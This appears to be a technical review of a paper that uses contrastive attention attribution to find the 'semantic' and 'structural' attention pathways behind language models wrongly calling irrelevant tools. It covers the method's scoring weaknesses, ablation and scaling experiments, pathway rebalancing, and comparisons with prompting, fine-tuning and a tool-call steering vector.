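| Tool instruction | A statement that the model may call functions |
| Tool start | The tag that opens the list of tools |
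| Tool definition | The tool's name, description and parameters |
| Tool end | The end of the list of tools |
| Output instruction | Directions for writing a call in the required format |
| System end | The marker that closes the system message |
| User start | The marker that opens the user's message |
| User query | The user's question |
| User end | The marker that closes the user's message |
| Assistant start | The marker that opens the model's reply |
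| Response | An empty reasoning block, since the reasoning mode is off |

Only the tool definition and the user query vary between prompts, and an original prompt differs from its counterfactual only in the tool definition. At the last token of the response span, the model chooses between calling the tool and refusing.

An attention link in CAA consists of a head, a source span and a target span. A head can read only from the same span or an earlier one, so twelve spans give 78 possible pairs. Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads, which makes 89,856 links, down from 52 million attention weights. The set of links is the same for every prompt.

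ToolACE and Watt-Tool need a different division because their prompts are ordered differently. Their output instruction comes before the tool definition, so its tokens can't contain information about the tool. In Qwen3 the output instruction comes after the tool definition, so a head that reads from the instruction might pick up information about the tool that earlier layers have stored there. A link with the same label may therefore have different functions in the two kinds of model.

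The ToolACE and Watt-Tool divisions also give the first token of the prompt its own span. Many heads use this token as an attention sink, so a separate span conveniently keeps its scores apart from those of the other tokens. In Qwen3, the first token shares a span with the rest of the opening marker.

### From group sums to contrastive scores

CAA calculates the importance of a link in the same way as Haklay and colleagues calculate the score of an abstract connection. For head $h$, source span $s_j$ and target span $s_i$, it adds up the estimated importance $I$ of every attention weight between the two spans and averages the sums over a group of prompts $\mathcal{D}$:

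$$\hat I^h_{s_i,s_j}(m, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \sum_{k \in s_i} \sum_{l \in s_j} I(m, \alpha^h_{k,l}, x)$$

The result still includes everything that supports the decision, such as links that recognise the format of a tool prompt. To isolate one factor, CAA compares the originals with their counterfactuals. It first replaces negative averages with zero and divides the others by the largest average in the same group:

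$$Z^h_{s_i,s_j}(m, \mathcal{D}) = \frac{\max\big(\hat I^h_{s_i,s_j}(m, \mathcal{D}),\, 0\big)}{\max_{h',\,s_p,\,s_q} \hat I^{h'}_{s_p,s_q}(m, \mathcal{D})}$$

It then subtracts the result for the counterfactuals $\mathcal{D}^*$ from the result for the originals. This is the contrastive importance score (CIS):

$$\text{CIS}^h_{s_i,s_j} = Z^h_{s_i,s_j}(m, \mathcal{D}) - Z^h_{s_i,s_j}(m, \mathcal{D}^*)$$

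The score is above zero when a link is more important, relative to the strongest link in its group, on the originals than on the counterfactuals. Liu and colleagues calculate it for two contrasts:

| | Semantic contrast | Structural contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | An irrelevant tool with fitting parameters, which the model refuses | An irrelevant tool with fitting parameters, which the model calls |
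| Counterfactuals | The right tool, which the model calls | The same irrelevant tool with one parameter substituted, which the model refuses |
| Metric | $m_{\text{sem}}$, which is higher when refusal is more likely | $m_{\text{str}}$, which is higher when a call is more likely |
| Purpose | To find links that check relevance | To find links that match details to parameters |

In both contrasts, a higher metric value means more support for the decision the model made on the originals. The highest-scoring links are therefore those that support this decision much more on the originals than on the counterfactuals.

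The 500 pairs for each contrast come from only 40% of the tool templates, so the researchers could later test the links on tools not used in the selection.

CAA averages each group before subtracting, so the score doesn't depend on which counterfactual belongs to which original. The pairing matters only because it puts the same user queries in both groups. Averaging first means CAA doesn't have to match tokens within pairs, but the score then can't show whether a link changes a little in every pair or a lot in a few.

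### An example with three links

Suppose a model has only three links, A, B and C, with the following average importances:

| Link | Originals | Counterfactuals | Normalised originals | Normalised counterfactuals | Contrastive score | Raw difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.15 | 0 |

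CAA would select link B first, because it is important on the originals and almost unimportant on the counterfactuals. The other two scores are harder to interpret. A scores zero even though its importance falls by 3, and C has a negative score with no change in importance.

Both results come from the normalisation. CAA divides the originals by 8 and the counterfactuals by 5, so a link needs to lose more than three-eighths of its importance to get a positive score. Link A loses exactly three-eighths and C loses nothing. In general, if a link's importance falls from $a$ to $b$ while the largest importance in the group falls from $M$ to $M^*$, and all four numbers are positive, the score is positive only if

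$$\frac{b}{a} < \frac{M^*}{M}$$

A negative score therefore means only that a link changed less favourably than the strongest link did. The link may still support the decision at least as much on the originals as on the counterfactuals.

### A link that ranks first in both groups scores zero

If the same link has the largest importance in both groups, CAA divides its importance by itself in each group, so its score is $1 - 1 = 0$. The score is 0 even if the link's raw importance falls from 8 to 0.01, as long as all other links fall below 0.01. The link would then never appear in the pathway, even though it might be the main reason the model changed its decision.

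More generally, the score can't detect a change that scales the importance of all links equally, such as a mechanism becoming weaker as a whole. If every link is half as important on the counterfactuals, the normalised values stay the same and every score is zero.

It still makes sense to normalise, because the model makes different decisions on the two sides and its output may be more sensitive on one side than on the other. If every score doubled for this reason alone, subtracting the raw scores would select the links that were largest to begin with. Liu and colleagues subtract normalised scores to remove the effects of features that both groups share. This removes them exactly for a link whose importance changes in proportion to that of the strongest link. However, the size of a link's effect may itself depend on the factor under study, and normalisation can't distinguish this from a general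 change in sensitivity.

Using the strongest link as the standard also makes every score depend on a single number. Suppose the true importance of A on the counterfactuals is 10, but saturation lowers the first-order estimate to 5. Correcting the estimate raises B's score from 0.55 to 0.65 and C's from −0.15 to 0.05, although nothing about B or C has changed. Exactly ablating the few strongest links in each group would therefore improve all the scores, not only those of the links tested.

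An unrelated link can have the same effect. If a fourth link scored 80 in both groups, CAA would divide everything by 80, so its scores would be the raw differences divided by 80. A would then rank second with 0.04 instead of scoring zero.

Researchers can reduce this dependence by dividing by the sum of all positive importances in a group. In the original example, the sums are 16 and 8, so the scores become −0.125 for A, 0.25 for B and −0.125 for C. A link at the top of both groups no longer has to score zero, but this method still can't detect a change that affects all links equally. A also looks worse than before. Link B ranks first with all three methods, while A's rank depends on the method. Since the methods use the same sums, comparing them takes almost no computation. Liu and colleagues report only the version that divides by the maximum.

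The score also favours links with large effects. It can't exceed the link's normalised importance on the originals, so a link that falls from 0.8 to 0 in the example would score only 0.1. This is reasonable if the aim is to find a few links that change the decision, but a mechanism made of many weak, specialised links would be hard to find.

### What the clipping removes

Replacing negative averages with zero restricts each contrast to links that support one outcome. On the PlayStation question, for example, a link's importance for refusal might be 2 with the Nintendo tool. With the PlayStation tool, it might be 0, or −4 if the link now supports a call. CAA gives the link the same score in both cases, although the change of tool affects the link much more in the second.

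The semantic contrast can find links that respond to a mismatch, but it misses those that respond only to a match, because they act only on the counterfactuals. Suppose a head matches "PlayStation" in the query to "playstation" in the tool's name and promotes a call. On the originals, which have the Nintendo tool, the head does nothing, so its importance is zero. On the counterfactuals, which have the right tool, its importance for refusal is negative, and CAA replaces that value with zero, so the link disappears.

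The structural contrast has a similar gap. A head that detects an empty parameter and promotes refusal would act only after the substitution, where its importance for a call is negative. Such heads may well exist, because adding an empty parameter greatly reduces wrong calls in ToolACE and Watt-Tool. To look for them, researchers could swap the two groups and use the opposite metric. They wouldn't have to run the model again, since changing the metric only reverses the sign of the estimates.

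### Cancellation inside a span

CAA adds signed scores within a link, so positive and negative scores can cancel, as they do over a whole prompt. For example, a head at the user query might attend to two parts of the Nintendo tool's definition. If attending to "switch" raised the refusal metric by 3 and attending to "region" lowered it by 3, the scores would sum to zero. The head would then appear unimportant even though it takes part in both processes that Liu and colleagues want to study.

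Averaging over prompts has the same effect when a link supports refusal in half of them and opposes it in the other half. CAA averages the individual sums before clipping, so the two halves cancel.

For some purposes, however, the signed sum is the right quantity. If researchers multiply all the weights in a link by a common factor $\rho$, the metric initially changes at the rate

$$\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial \rho}\right|_{\rho = 1} = \sum_{k \in s_i} \sum_{l \in s_j} \alpha_{k,l}\, \frac{\partial m}{\partial \alpha_{k,l}}$$

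This is the sum that CAA calculates for a single prompt. Strengthening the head in the example would strengthen its reading of both "switch" and "region", and the two effects would cancel in the model as well. The signed sum is therefore a good guide to the effect of strengthening or weakening the whole link, but it can hide what the head does with individual tokens. Adding up the positive and negative scores separately would distinguish a head with two opposing effects (totals of 3 and −3, for example) from one that has little effect of any kind (0.1 and −0.1).

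### Long spans

A span of 100 tokens and another of 20 have 2,000 weights between them. If each weight has an importance of 0.002, the link between the spans has a total importance of 4 and would rank above a link between two single tokens with an importance of 3. This is the overestimation that Haklay and colleagues measured, on a smaller scale.

The length of the target span probably matters more than that of the source. A head's attention weights sum to 1 for each target token, so a longer source span can at most take a larger share of a fixed total, while each additional target token adds 1 to the total. If the user query has 20 tokens, the head's weights sum to 20 across the query's tokens but only to 1 for the last token of the prompt. The same amount of attention may matter much less at the query than at the last token, but if many selected links write to the query, its length may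 be part of the reason.

Dividing each sum by the number of weights would create the opposite problem. In a link with 2,000 weights, one decisive weight with an importance score of 6 would give an average of 0.003. Comparing the sum with the largest single score in the link is a better check. If the two are close, one weight accounts for most of the effect. If the sum is far larger, the effect is spread over many weights.

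Differences in length between the groups could also distort the contrast. The two sides share the same queries. In the semantic contrast, their tools also come from the same families of sibling tools, so the average lengths are probably similar. In the structural contrast, the substituted parameter's description might be longer or shorter than the original's. Researchers can check this by counting the tokens in each group.

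### One span for the whole tool definition

Liu and colleagues treat the tool definition as one span, although the semantic contrast mainly concerns its name and description, while the structural contrast mainly concerns its parameters. If the same link scores high in both contrasts, we can't tell from the scores whether the head attends to different tokens in each, such as "switch" in one and "region" in the other, or to the same tokens in both.

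Dividing the span can also change which links CAA selects. In the example with three links, suppose that A reads the tool definition and that researchers split it into one link for the tool's name and another for its parameters. On the originals, the importance of 8 divides into 5 for the name and 3 for the parameters. On the counterfactuals, the 5 divides into 4 and 1. The largest values are now 6 and 4, which gives these scores:

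| Link | Originals | Counterfactuals | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, name | 5 | 4 | −0.17 |
| A, parameters | 3 | 1 | 0.25 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C | 2 | 2 | −0.17 |

The undivided link scored zero, but after it is divided, the part that reads the parameters has the second-highest score. The model and prompts are the same in both cases, so a ranking of links always depends on the chosen spans.

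Researchers could easily divide the tool definition more finely, because it has separate fields for the name, the description and each parameter. They would only have to add up the existing scores of the individual weights differently. The finer division would show whether links in the semantic pathway mostly read the name and those in the structural pathway mostly read the parameters, as their supposed functions suggest. It wouldn't separate the two factors perfectly, since the word "Nintendo" also occurs in the description of the `region` parameter.

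Dividing the user query into spans is harder because users mention the platform and the region in any order, which would break the rule that spans always have the same order. The rule isn't essential for links between the tool definition and the query, because the whole definition comes before the query and every word in the query can attend to it. Researchers could therefore label "PlayStation" and "Canadian" wherever they occur. Only links between words within the query would depend on the order.

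### Selecting the links

The last step is to rank all links by contrastive score and keep the top $k$. Liu and colleagues usually set $k$ to 2% of the number of attention heads. For Qwen3-8B, this keeps 23 of nearly 90,000 links for each pathway. Several of these may belong to the same head, since a head has a separate link for every pair of spans.

Whether a link near the cutoff is selected may depend on which 500 pairs the researchers drew. Resampling those pairs with replacement and repeating the selection would show which links appear every time. Liu and colleagues don't report such a test, so the general pattern of the selected links is more trustworthy than the presence of any one link.

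The links that CAA selects also don't have to connect to one another, and CAA doesn't score the MLPs that may process information between them. By contrast, Haklay and colleagues build their circuits backwards from the output, at each step adding the highest-scoring connection that leads to a part already in the circuit. They then remove any parts that have no path back to the input. In CAA, one selected link might carry information from the tool definition to the query in layer 20, and another from the query to the last token in layer 15. Information can't flow from the first to the second, because layer 15 comes before layer 20. A pathway in CAA is therefore a set of links that favour the same outcome, and showing that they pass information to one another would take a separate test.

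## Reading the pathways and testing them by intervention

Liu and colleagues applied CAA to three Qwen3 models (4B, 8B and 14B), ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B. In all five, the selected links trace a similar route. Information about the tool moves first to the user's query and then to the last span of the prompt, where the model chooses between a call and a refusal. Some of it passes through the marker that closes the user's message on the way. The query comes after the tool definition, so its tokens are the first where the model can compare what the user wants with what the tool does.

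The researchers call the links from the semantic contrast the semantic pathway. They believe it checks whether the tool serves the user's goal and suppresses the call if it doesn't. The links from the structural contrast form the structural pathway, which they believe matches details to parameters and promotes a call.

### Where the pathways run

In Qwen3-8B, apart from the first layer, the semantic pathway lies roughly in layers 12 to 25 of the model's 36, and the structural pathway in layers 7 to 23. The two differ more clearly in which spans they connect. Many semantic links involve the user query, while the structural pathway strongly connects the last span back to the output instruction, the text that explains how to write a call. The 4B and 14B models show the same pattern.

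ToolACE and Watt-Tool differ from the Qwen3 models and from each other. In ToolACE, more of the semantic pathway is at the tool definition, and it reads heavily from the tool instruction, which tells the model to point out when no function is suitable. In Watt-Tool, the structural pathway is more concentrated at the tool definition. Neither model's structural pathway is concentrated at the output instruction.

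Both models are fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and use almost the same prompt, so the differences between them probably come from their fine-tuning. Some differences could also be noise, since CAA selects only about 20 links per pathway in each model. But the comparison suggests that a pathway found in one model is a poor guide to which spans matter in another, even if both started from the same weights.

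### Two explanations for the output instruction

Liu and colleagues suggest that focusing too much on formatting biases the Qwen3 models towards tools whose parameters fit. But the output instruction doesn't name any particular tool's parameters, so a head that attends to it may not be matching anything.

One explanation is that earlier layers store a summary of the tool's parameters at the instruction's tokens. Only the Qwen3 models' prompt order allows this, which would explain why the structural pathways of ToolACE and Watt-Tool don't focus on the instruction.

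The other explanation is that reading the format makes any call more likely, whether or not the parameters fit. Gong and colleagues provide evidence for this from programming tasks in Qwen3-8B. When they removed only the format template, the average probability of a call on neutral requests fell from 0.85 to less than one in a million. When they instead kept the template and removed the tool definition, so that the prompt listed no tool, the probability rose to 1.00.

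An effect that is the same for every tool should mostly cancel out in CAA's contrast. It could remain if heads read the format more strongly when the model is already likely to make a tool call. Gong and colleagues found three heads that do this, in layers 29 and 33. These heads can't be part of CAA's structural pathway in Qwen3-8B because that pathway ends at layer 23, but earlier heads might behave the same way.

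Moving the output instruction in front of the tool definition in the Qwen3 prompt would help distinguish the two explanations. If the last span still read the instruction more strongly when the parameters fit, stored information about the tool could not be the reason.

### Measuring the strength of each pathway

To measure how strongly each pathway influences a decision, Liu and colleagues took its 100 highest-ranked links, divided them into ten groups of ten, and set one group to zero at a time. For semantic links they recorded the drop in $m_{\text{sem}}$, which measures support for a refusal, and for structural links the drop in $m_{\text{str}}$, which measures support for a call. This method measures effects exactly, whereas the ranking used gradient estimates. They used 500 prompts from $D_1$ on which the model wrongly called the tool and 500 on which it refused. None of these prompts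 involved tools they had used to select the links.

In Qwen3-8B, the semantic pathway was weaker and the structural pathway was stronger on the wrong calls than on the refusals. The researchers conclude that the relative strength of the two pathways determines the decision.

On the published plots, zeroing ten semantic links in Qwen3-8B changes the metric by up to roughly 30, which changes the ratio of the two probabilities by a factor of about ten trillion. For comparison, in the programming prompts of Gong and colleagues, the tool-call logit differs by only about 7 between requests that lead to a call and requests that don't. Zeroing these links therefore probably removes much more than information about whether the tool is suitable. The largest effects in ToolACE and Watt-Tool are only about 5 or 6.

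The direction of the difference is partly expected, because CAA picked the semantic links for supporting refusal more when the model refuses than when it calls the right tool. But in the strength test the tool is irrelevant in both groups, so a link that responded only to irrelevance should be equally strong in both. The semantic links may be weaker on the wrong calls because the model failed to detect the mismatch, which would explain the error. They may also merely reflect a decision that the model makes elsewhere.

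Liu and colleagues also measured both pathways from $D_0$ to $D_4$, as the tools gain up to four more fitting parameters. The structural pathway grows stronger and the semantic pathway weaker. In Qwen3-8B, the effect of zeroing the semantic pathway ranges from roughly 25 down to 8, and the effect of zeroing the structural pathway ranges from roughly 6 up to 14. In ToolACE, the semantic effect stays between about 5.0 and 5.8.

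This trend matches the rise in wrong calls, but it also casts doubt on the labels. The tools in $D_4$ are no more relevant than those in $D_0$, so adding parameters should not weaken the semantic pathway if it responded only to relevance. The pathway may weaken because the longer queries in $D_4$ draw attention away from the words that matter, such as "PlayStation".

Another possibility is that the mix of tool calls and refusals changes. Qwen3-8B calls the tool on about 30% of $D_0$ and 82% of $D_4$ in the test set. If zeroing the semantic pathway always lowered the metric by 25 when the model refuses and by 5 when it calls the tool, the average effect would fall from 18.9 to 8.5, even though adding parameters didn't change the effect within either group. The published averages don't separate calls from refusals, so we can't rule this out from them.

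### Scaling a pathway up or down

If the pathways control the decision, changing their strength should change how often the model calls the tool. Liu and colleagues multiplied every attention weight in a selected link by a factor $\rho$:

$$\alpha^h_{k,l} \leftarrow \rho \cdot \alpha^h_{k,l}, \qquad k \in s_i,\; l \in s_j$$

A factor of 0 removes the link, 1 leaves it unchanged, and 2 doubles it. As with zeroing, the head's other weights don't change, so with a factor above 1 the weights add up to more than 1.

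The table shows the tool invocation rate in percent on 500 test prompts, all with irrelevant tools.

| Model | Links per pathway | Unchanged | Semantic × 0.5 | Semantic × 1.5 | Structural × 0.5 | Structural × 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23 | 60 | 97 | 13 | 14 | 94 |
| Qwen3-8B | 23 | 53 | 100 | 6 | 21 | 84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32 | 59 | 98 | 10 | 9 | 93 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 20 | 50 | 99 | 10 | 28 | 76 |
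| Watt-Tool-8B | 20 | 14 | 84 | 1 | 4 | 33 |

In every model, strengthening the semantic pathway lowers the rate and strengthening the structural pathway raises it. Even moderate changes have a large effect. In Qwen3-8B, the rate falls from 84% with the semantic pathway at 0.8 to 25% at 1.2.

The number of links matters more for the structural pathway than for the semantic one. With 11 links instead of 23, halving the semantic pathway in Qwen3-8B still raises the rate to 96%, but halving the structural pathway lowers it only to 36%. With 34 links, the rates are 100% and 17%.

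With the semantic pathway removed altogether, all five models call the wrong tool on at least 97% of prompts. Without the structural pathway, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B almost never call the wrong tool, but Qwen3-8B still does on 10% of prompts and ToolACE on 12%. In those two models, some wrong calls don't depend on the selected structural links.

### Why the opposite effects are partly built in

The opposite directions of these results follow in part from how CAA selects links, so the results are weaker evidence for two competing mechanisms than they appear. The two metrics are exact negatives of each other. CAA selects semantic links because they raise one metric and structural links because they raise the other, so it has already sorted the links by whether they oppose or promote a call.

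This is exact for small changes. As with a single link, scaling the selected links together initially changes the average metric at a rate equal to the sum of their importances before normalisation. A link can have a positive contrastive score only if its importance on the originals is positive. Slightly strengthening the semantic links must therefore raise $m_{\text{sem}}$ on the prompts that CAA used to select them, and slightly strengthening the structural links must likewise raise $m_{\text{str}}$. This would hold even if none of the links had anything to do with relevance or parameters.

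The effects carry over to new tools and persist when the factor is far from 1, and a few dozen links out of tens of thousands are enough to reverse most decisions. The selection doesn't guarantee any of these findings, so they are evidence that CAA picks out links with a large influence on tool calls.

The scaling results aren't evidence that the contrast between originals and counterfactuals was necessary. Ranking links by their importance on the originals alone would also produce one set that opposes calls and another that promotes them, and their effects might be just as large. The researchers could check this with their existing scores by running the scaling test on the uncontrasted links and comparing how well each set separates wrong calls from correct ones.

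### Rebalancing the pathways to prevent wrong calls

Liu and colleagues next strengthened the semantic pathway and weakened the structural one at the same time, to reduce wrong calls without losing correct ones. They tried all 25 combinations of five factors from 1.1 to 1.5 for the semantic pathway and five from 0.5 to 0.9 for the structural one. They chose among these using a validation set whose tool templates appear in neither the training nor the test set.

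A combination of factors had to reduce wrong calls by at least 60% and stay within a 3% limit on prompts with the right tool. The paper describes this limit as an increase in the tool invocation rate, but calls are correct on these prompts, so the researchers presumably mean a decrease. No combination met the limit for Qwen3-4B, so they relaxed it to 6% for that model. Among the combinations that qualified, they chose the one with the smallest sum of the wrong-call rate with the irrelevant tool and the missed-call rate with the right one. They don't report which factors they chose.

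The sum weights both errors equally. For a tool that transfers money, a wrong call could be much worse than a missed one, so a developer might choose stronger factors.

The table shows tool invocation rates in percent on the test templates for the unchanged model, the rebalanced model, and a simple alternative that adds a system prompt instruction to point out when none of the tools can be used.

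| Model | $D_0$ unchanged | $D_0$ instruction | $D_0$ rebalanced | $D_4$ unchanged | $D_4$ instruction | $D_4$ rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.6 | 27.1 | 8.3 | 89.8 | 76.0 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.4 | 19.9 | 4.3 | 82.4 | 66.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 41.4 | 24.3 | 5.6 | 91.0 | 65.7 | 21.2 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 38.0 | 39.1 | 3.4 | 68.0 | 67.7 | 11.5 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 8.7 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 39.5 | 38.1 | 12.7 |

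Across all models and all five datasets, rebalancing lowers the rate by an average of 45.6 percentage points, a relative drop of about four-fifths. Qwen3-4B improves least and still makes a wrong call on more than a third of the $D_4$ prompts.

The transfer to new tools is the most convincing part of the result. The test prompts come from a separate 40% of the templates, so the links don't depend on the particular tools used to find them. The prompts used to select the links were filtered by outcome, but the test prompts were not. This answers one worry about the filtering, because the pathways evidently affect most wrong calls, not only those that changing one parameter can reverse.

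The test still resembles the training data in other ways. The same process generates all the templates and queries, and it puts the name of the tool's class in every query. Links that only match words would therefore transfer to new templates as well as links that represent what a tool does.

### What happens to correct calls

A model that never calls a tool would score a perfect 0% on SABEval, so the effect on correct calls matters as much as the effect on wrong ones. Liu and colleagues measured the effect on correct calls with ACEBench, which requires a model to choose the correct tools and fill in their parameters. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 71% to 67% on single-call tasks but rose from 62% to 66% on parallel-call tasks. No other model changed by more than two points on either kind. Averaged over the five models, accuracy fell by 1.6 points on single calls and rose by 0.6 points on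 parallel calls.

Rebalancing therefore doesn't seriously damage tool use in general. The researchers don't report how many ACEBench tasks they used, so it is hard to tell whether Qwen3-8B's four-point drop is real. With 100 tasks, an accuracy of about 70% would have a standard error of 4.6 points, so the drop could easily be chance.

ACEBench is also an easier test than the most relevant comparison, in which the model gets the same query once with the Nintendo tool and once with the PlayStation tool. The 3% limit shows that most correct calls of this kind remained correct on the validation templates. The researchers report no corresponding figure for the test templates.

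Even if rebalancing preserves nearly all correct calls, it might only make the model more reluctant to call tools in general. Suppose that $m_{\text{str}}$ is around 8 with the right tool and between −2 and 3 with the wrong one. Subtracting 4 from the logit of the tool-call token would then stop every wrong call and keep every correct one, without any knowledge of the model's attention heads.

This simple change is the natural baseline for the experiment, but Liu and colleagues don't report it. One could adjust the subtracted number until the wrong-call rate matches the rebalanced model's, then compare how many correct calls each version makes. If rebalancing preserved more correct calls, it would be using information about the tool and not just raising the threshold for a call.

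### Prompting, examples and fine-tuning

The added instruction lowers the rate of wrong calls by 11.2 points on average over the five models. It has little effect in ToolACE and Watt-Tool, whose default prompts already contain almost the same sentence, so this average understates how well prompting compares with rebalancing. For the three Qwen3 models, the instruction lowers the rate by 18.6 points on average, still far less than the 53.2 points from rebalancing.

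For Qwen3-8B, the researchers tested two more kinds of prompt and a fine-tuned version. One prompt included a complete example with a tool definition, a query and a correct refusal. The other summarised such an example, explaining that a tool for finding the most visited zoo is unsuitable for a question about museums. For fine-tuning, they used LoRA, which trains small additional matrices instead of changing the model's original weights. The table gives tool invocation rates in percent.

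| Method | $D_0$ | $D_1$ | $D_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.4 | 51.6 | 82.4 |
| Instruction | 19.9 | 34.3 | 66.2 |
| Complete example | 63.7 | 84.1 | 97.0 |
| Summarised example | 30.5 | 49.4 | 80.0 |
| Rebalanced pathways | 4.3 | 6.5 | 11.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.4 | 2.5 | 4.4 |

The complete example more than doubles the rate on $D_0$, even though it demonstrates a refusal. Liu and colleagues suggest that another full tool definition strengthens the bias. They used only one randomly chosen example, so the increase could also come from something particular to it. Repeating the test with several examples, including some with a tool on an unrelated topic, would show whether the fitting parameters in the example cause the increase.

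The summarised example barely helps, even though it describes exactly the error that the model makes. The shorter general instruction works better. Prompting might still solve the problem, because the researchers tried only three prompts, and none included an instruction to compare the tool's purpose with the user's goal before answering.

Fine-tuning does better than rebalancing on all five datasets, with wrong-call rates between 1.4% and 4.4%. The researchers describe fine-tuning as a black box and point out that rebalancing needs no training and has an adjustable strength. Those are advantages, but someone who only wants fewer wrong calls might still prefer fine-tuning.

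We can't tell from the available results which of the two is better overall, because the results don't include the fine-tuned model's accuracy on ACEBench or how often it calls the right sibling tool. Training on refusals may have made the model too cautious, in which case its low rates on SABEval would be misleading.

### Comparing the pathways with random links

None of the experiments compares the selected links with other links. Scaling 23 random links might also change many decisions, particularly if some of them belong to influential heads.

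Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed a test of whether removing a circuit does more damage than removing random circuits of the same size. They examined four circuits that other researchers had found in small transformers, including those for indirect object identification and for completing a year with a larger number. For each one, they drew 100 random circuits and compared the damage from removing each with the damage from removing the original. A circuit passed if they could conclude with 95% confidence that removing it does more damage than removing at least 90% of random circuits.

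The results depended on where the random circuits came from. All four circuits passed when Shi and colleagues drew the random ones only from connections outside the circuit, but a circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions failed when they drew from the whole model. Size also affected the results of the other such test, which checks whether a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour better than random circuits do. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge its quality.

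They also found that they could remove about half the connections in the published circuit for completing years, and about a fifth of those in the published circuit for indirect object identification, without making either circuit less faithful to the model. Removing the selected links from CAA's pathways one at a time would similarly show whether all 23 contribute or only a few.

For CAA, researchers could draw 100 random sets of 23 links, scale the links in each set by 1.5, and measure the tool invocation rate on the same 500 prompts. This would take 50,000 forward passes. Under Shi and colleagues' standard, the selected set would have to change the rate more than at least 96 of the random sets do.

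The choice of random links determines how much this test can show. Qwen3-8B has nearly 90,000 links, and most of them probably have little influence on anything, so an arbitrary set would be a weak baseline. A fairer comparison would use links from the same layers that connect the same spans and carry a similar amount of attention. If scaling these had little effect, that would support the claim that particular heads matter and not just the connection between, say, the tool definition and the query.

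Gong and colleagues used a control of this kind for the tool-call vector, a single direction in the residual stream that controls whether Qwen3-8B opens a call. In multi-turn conversations, a random vector of the same length changed no more than 1.5% of the decisions they tested. The model's decisions are therefore stable against at least some disturbances of that size, but this result doesn't show the same for attention links.

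### Testing the labels "semantic" and "structural"

A random-link control could show that the pathways differ from random links, but not what they do. The pathways' labels imply more specific predictions, which researchers could test by varying relevance and fit independently. The table lists what each pathway should do if its label is correct.

| Tool | Semantic pathway's support for refusal | Structural pathway's support for a call |
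|---|---|---|
| PlayStation tool, parameters fit | Weak | Strong |
| Nintendo tool, parameters fit | Strong | Strong |
| PlayStation tool, one parameter substituted | Weak | Weaker |
| Nintendo tool, one parameter substituted | Strong | Weaker |

If the pathways only reflect the model's decision, their strength should instead depend on whether the model calls the tool, regardless of the reason. The third row, the combination missing from SABEval, best separates these two possibilities. In that row, the missing value is the only reason not to call the tool, so the semantic pathway should play no part in a refusal.

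Researchers could also test the structural pathway on prompts where Qwen3-8B still calls the wrong tool after a substitution. If the pathway matches details to parameters, it should weaken on these prompts too, even though the decision stays the same.

Another test uses tools drawn at random, whose parameters don't fit the query. With the semantic pathway removed, Qwen3-8B calls sibling tools on every prompt, but it should still refuse to call most random tools because the structural pathway gives little support for calling them. If it also called these tools, that would mean the semantic links suppress tool calls in general rather than only checking relevance.

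One way to test ToolACE's semantic pathway, which reads the instruction to point out unsuitable functions, is to delete that sentence from the prompt. This should weaken the pathway and lead to more wrong calls. If neither happens, the heads might be reading the span for another reason, for example because earlier layers stored general information about the task there.

Researchers could test whether the selected links pass information to one another by blocking the links that carry tool information to the query, then measuring how much the links from the query to the last span still affect the decision. If those later links kept their full effect, they would be carrying something other than the tool information from the earlier links.

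Finally, nobody has tested the pathways in multi-turn tasks, where wrong calls do the most harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover these tasks, in which earlier calls and their results remain in the prompt. Such a prompt may contain several user messages, so researchers would first have to decide which one counts as the user query.

A prompt that offers both the Nintendo tool and the PlayStation tool would be a useful intermediate step. With the existing spans, both definitions would fall within the tool-definition span, so scaling a link from that span would change how strongly a head reads both tools. The rebalanced model would have to choose the PlayStation tool over the Nintendo tool, and a general tendency to avoid tool calls wouldn't help it do that.

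## Other evidence on how models decide to call a tool

CAA compares prompts that have the same user request but different tools. Gong and colleagues instead keep the tool fixed in their coding prompts and vary a single verb in the request, such as "save" or "explore", which determines whether Qwen3-8B calls the tool. They also look for a direction in the residual stream rather than a set of attention links. If the two-pathway account is right, it should be compatible with their findings.

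### Where the decision settles

Gong and colleagues used 300 of their 500 pairs to study the mechanism and kept 200 for testing. To find where the model makes the decision, they ran each held-out request for a discussion and replaced the residual stream at one position with its value from the matching request for an action. They repeated this across the layers for two positions, the verb and the last token of the prompt. Both have the same role in every prompt, so they didn't have to match any other tokens.

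The effect of patching shifts from the verb to the last token in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, replacing the state at the last token makes the model call the tool on 100% of the held-out discussion requests. By that layer, the last token has received enough information about the verb to determine whether the model calls the tool. This fits the end of the route found with CAA, from the user query to the last span.

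### The tool-call vector

The researchers then averaged the difference between the two kinds of request at this layer and position:

$$\mu_\Delta = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300}\Big(h^{(24)}(x_i^{\text{action}}) - h^{(24)}(x_i^{\text{discussion}})\Big)$$

Here $h^{(24)}(x)$ is the residual stream at the last token of prompt $x$ as it enters layer 24. Adding this tool-call vector to the held-out discussion requests raised the call rate from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from the action requests lowered the rate from 100% to 0%. The logit of the tool-call token normally differs by 7.17 between the two kinds of request. Adding the vector raised the logit by 7.39 and subtracting it lowered the logit by 7.48, so one average vector accounts for the whole difference.

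There is some evidence that the vector does not just encode "write the tool-call token next", which is a possibility because the researchers kept only pairs whose decision flips. When they converted the intermediate states directly into logits, the tool-call logit did not differ by more than 1 between the two kinds of request until layer 27. The state at layer 24 therefore controls the decision before the difference in that logit becomes large.

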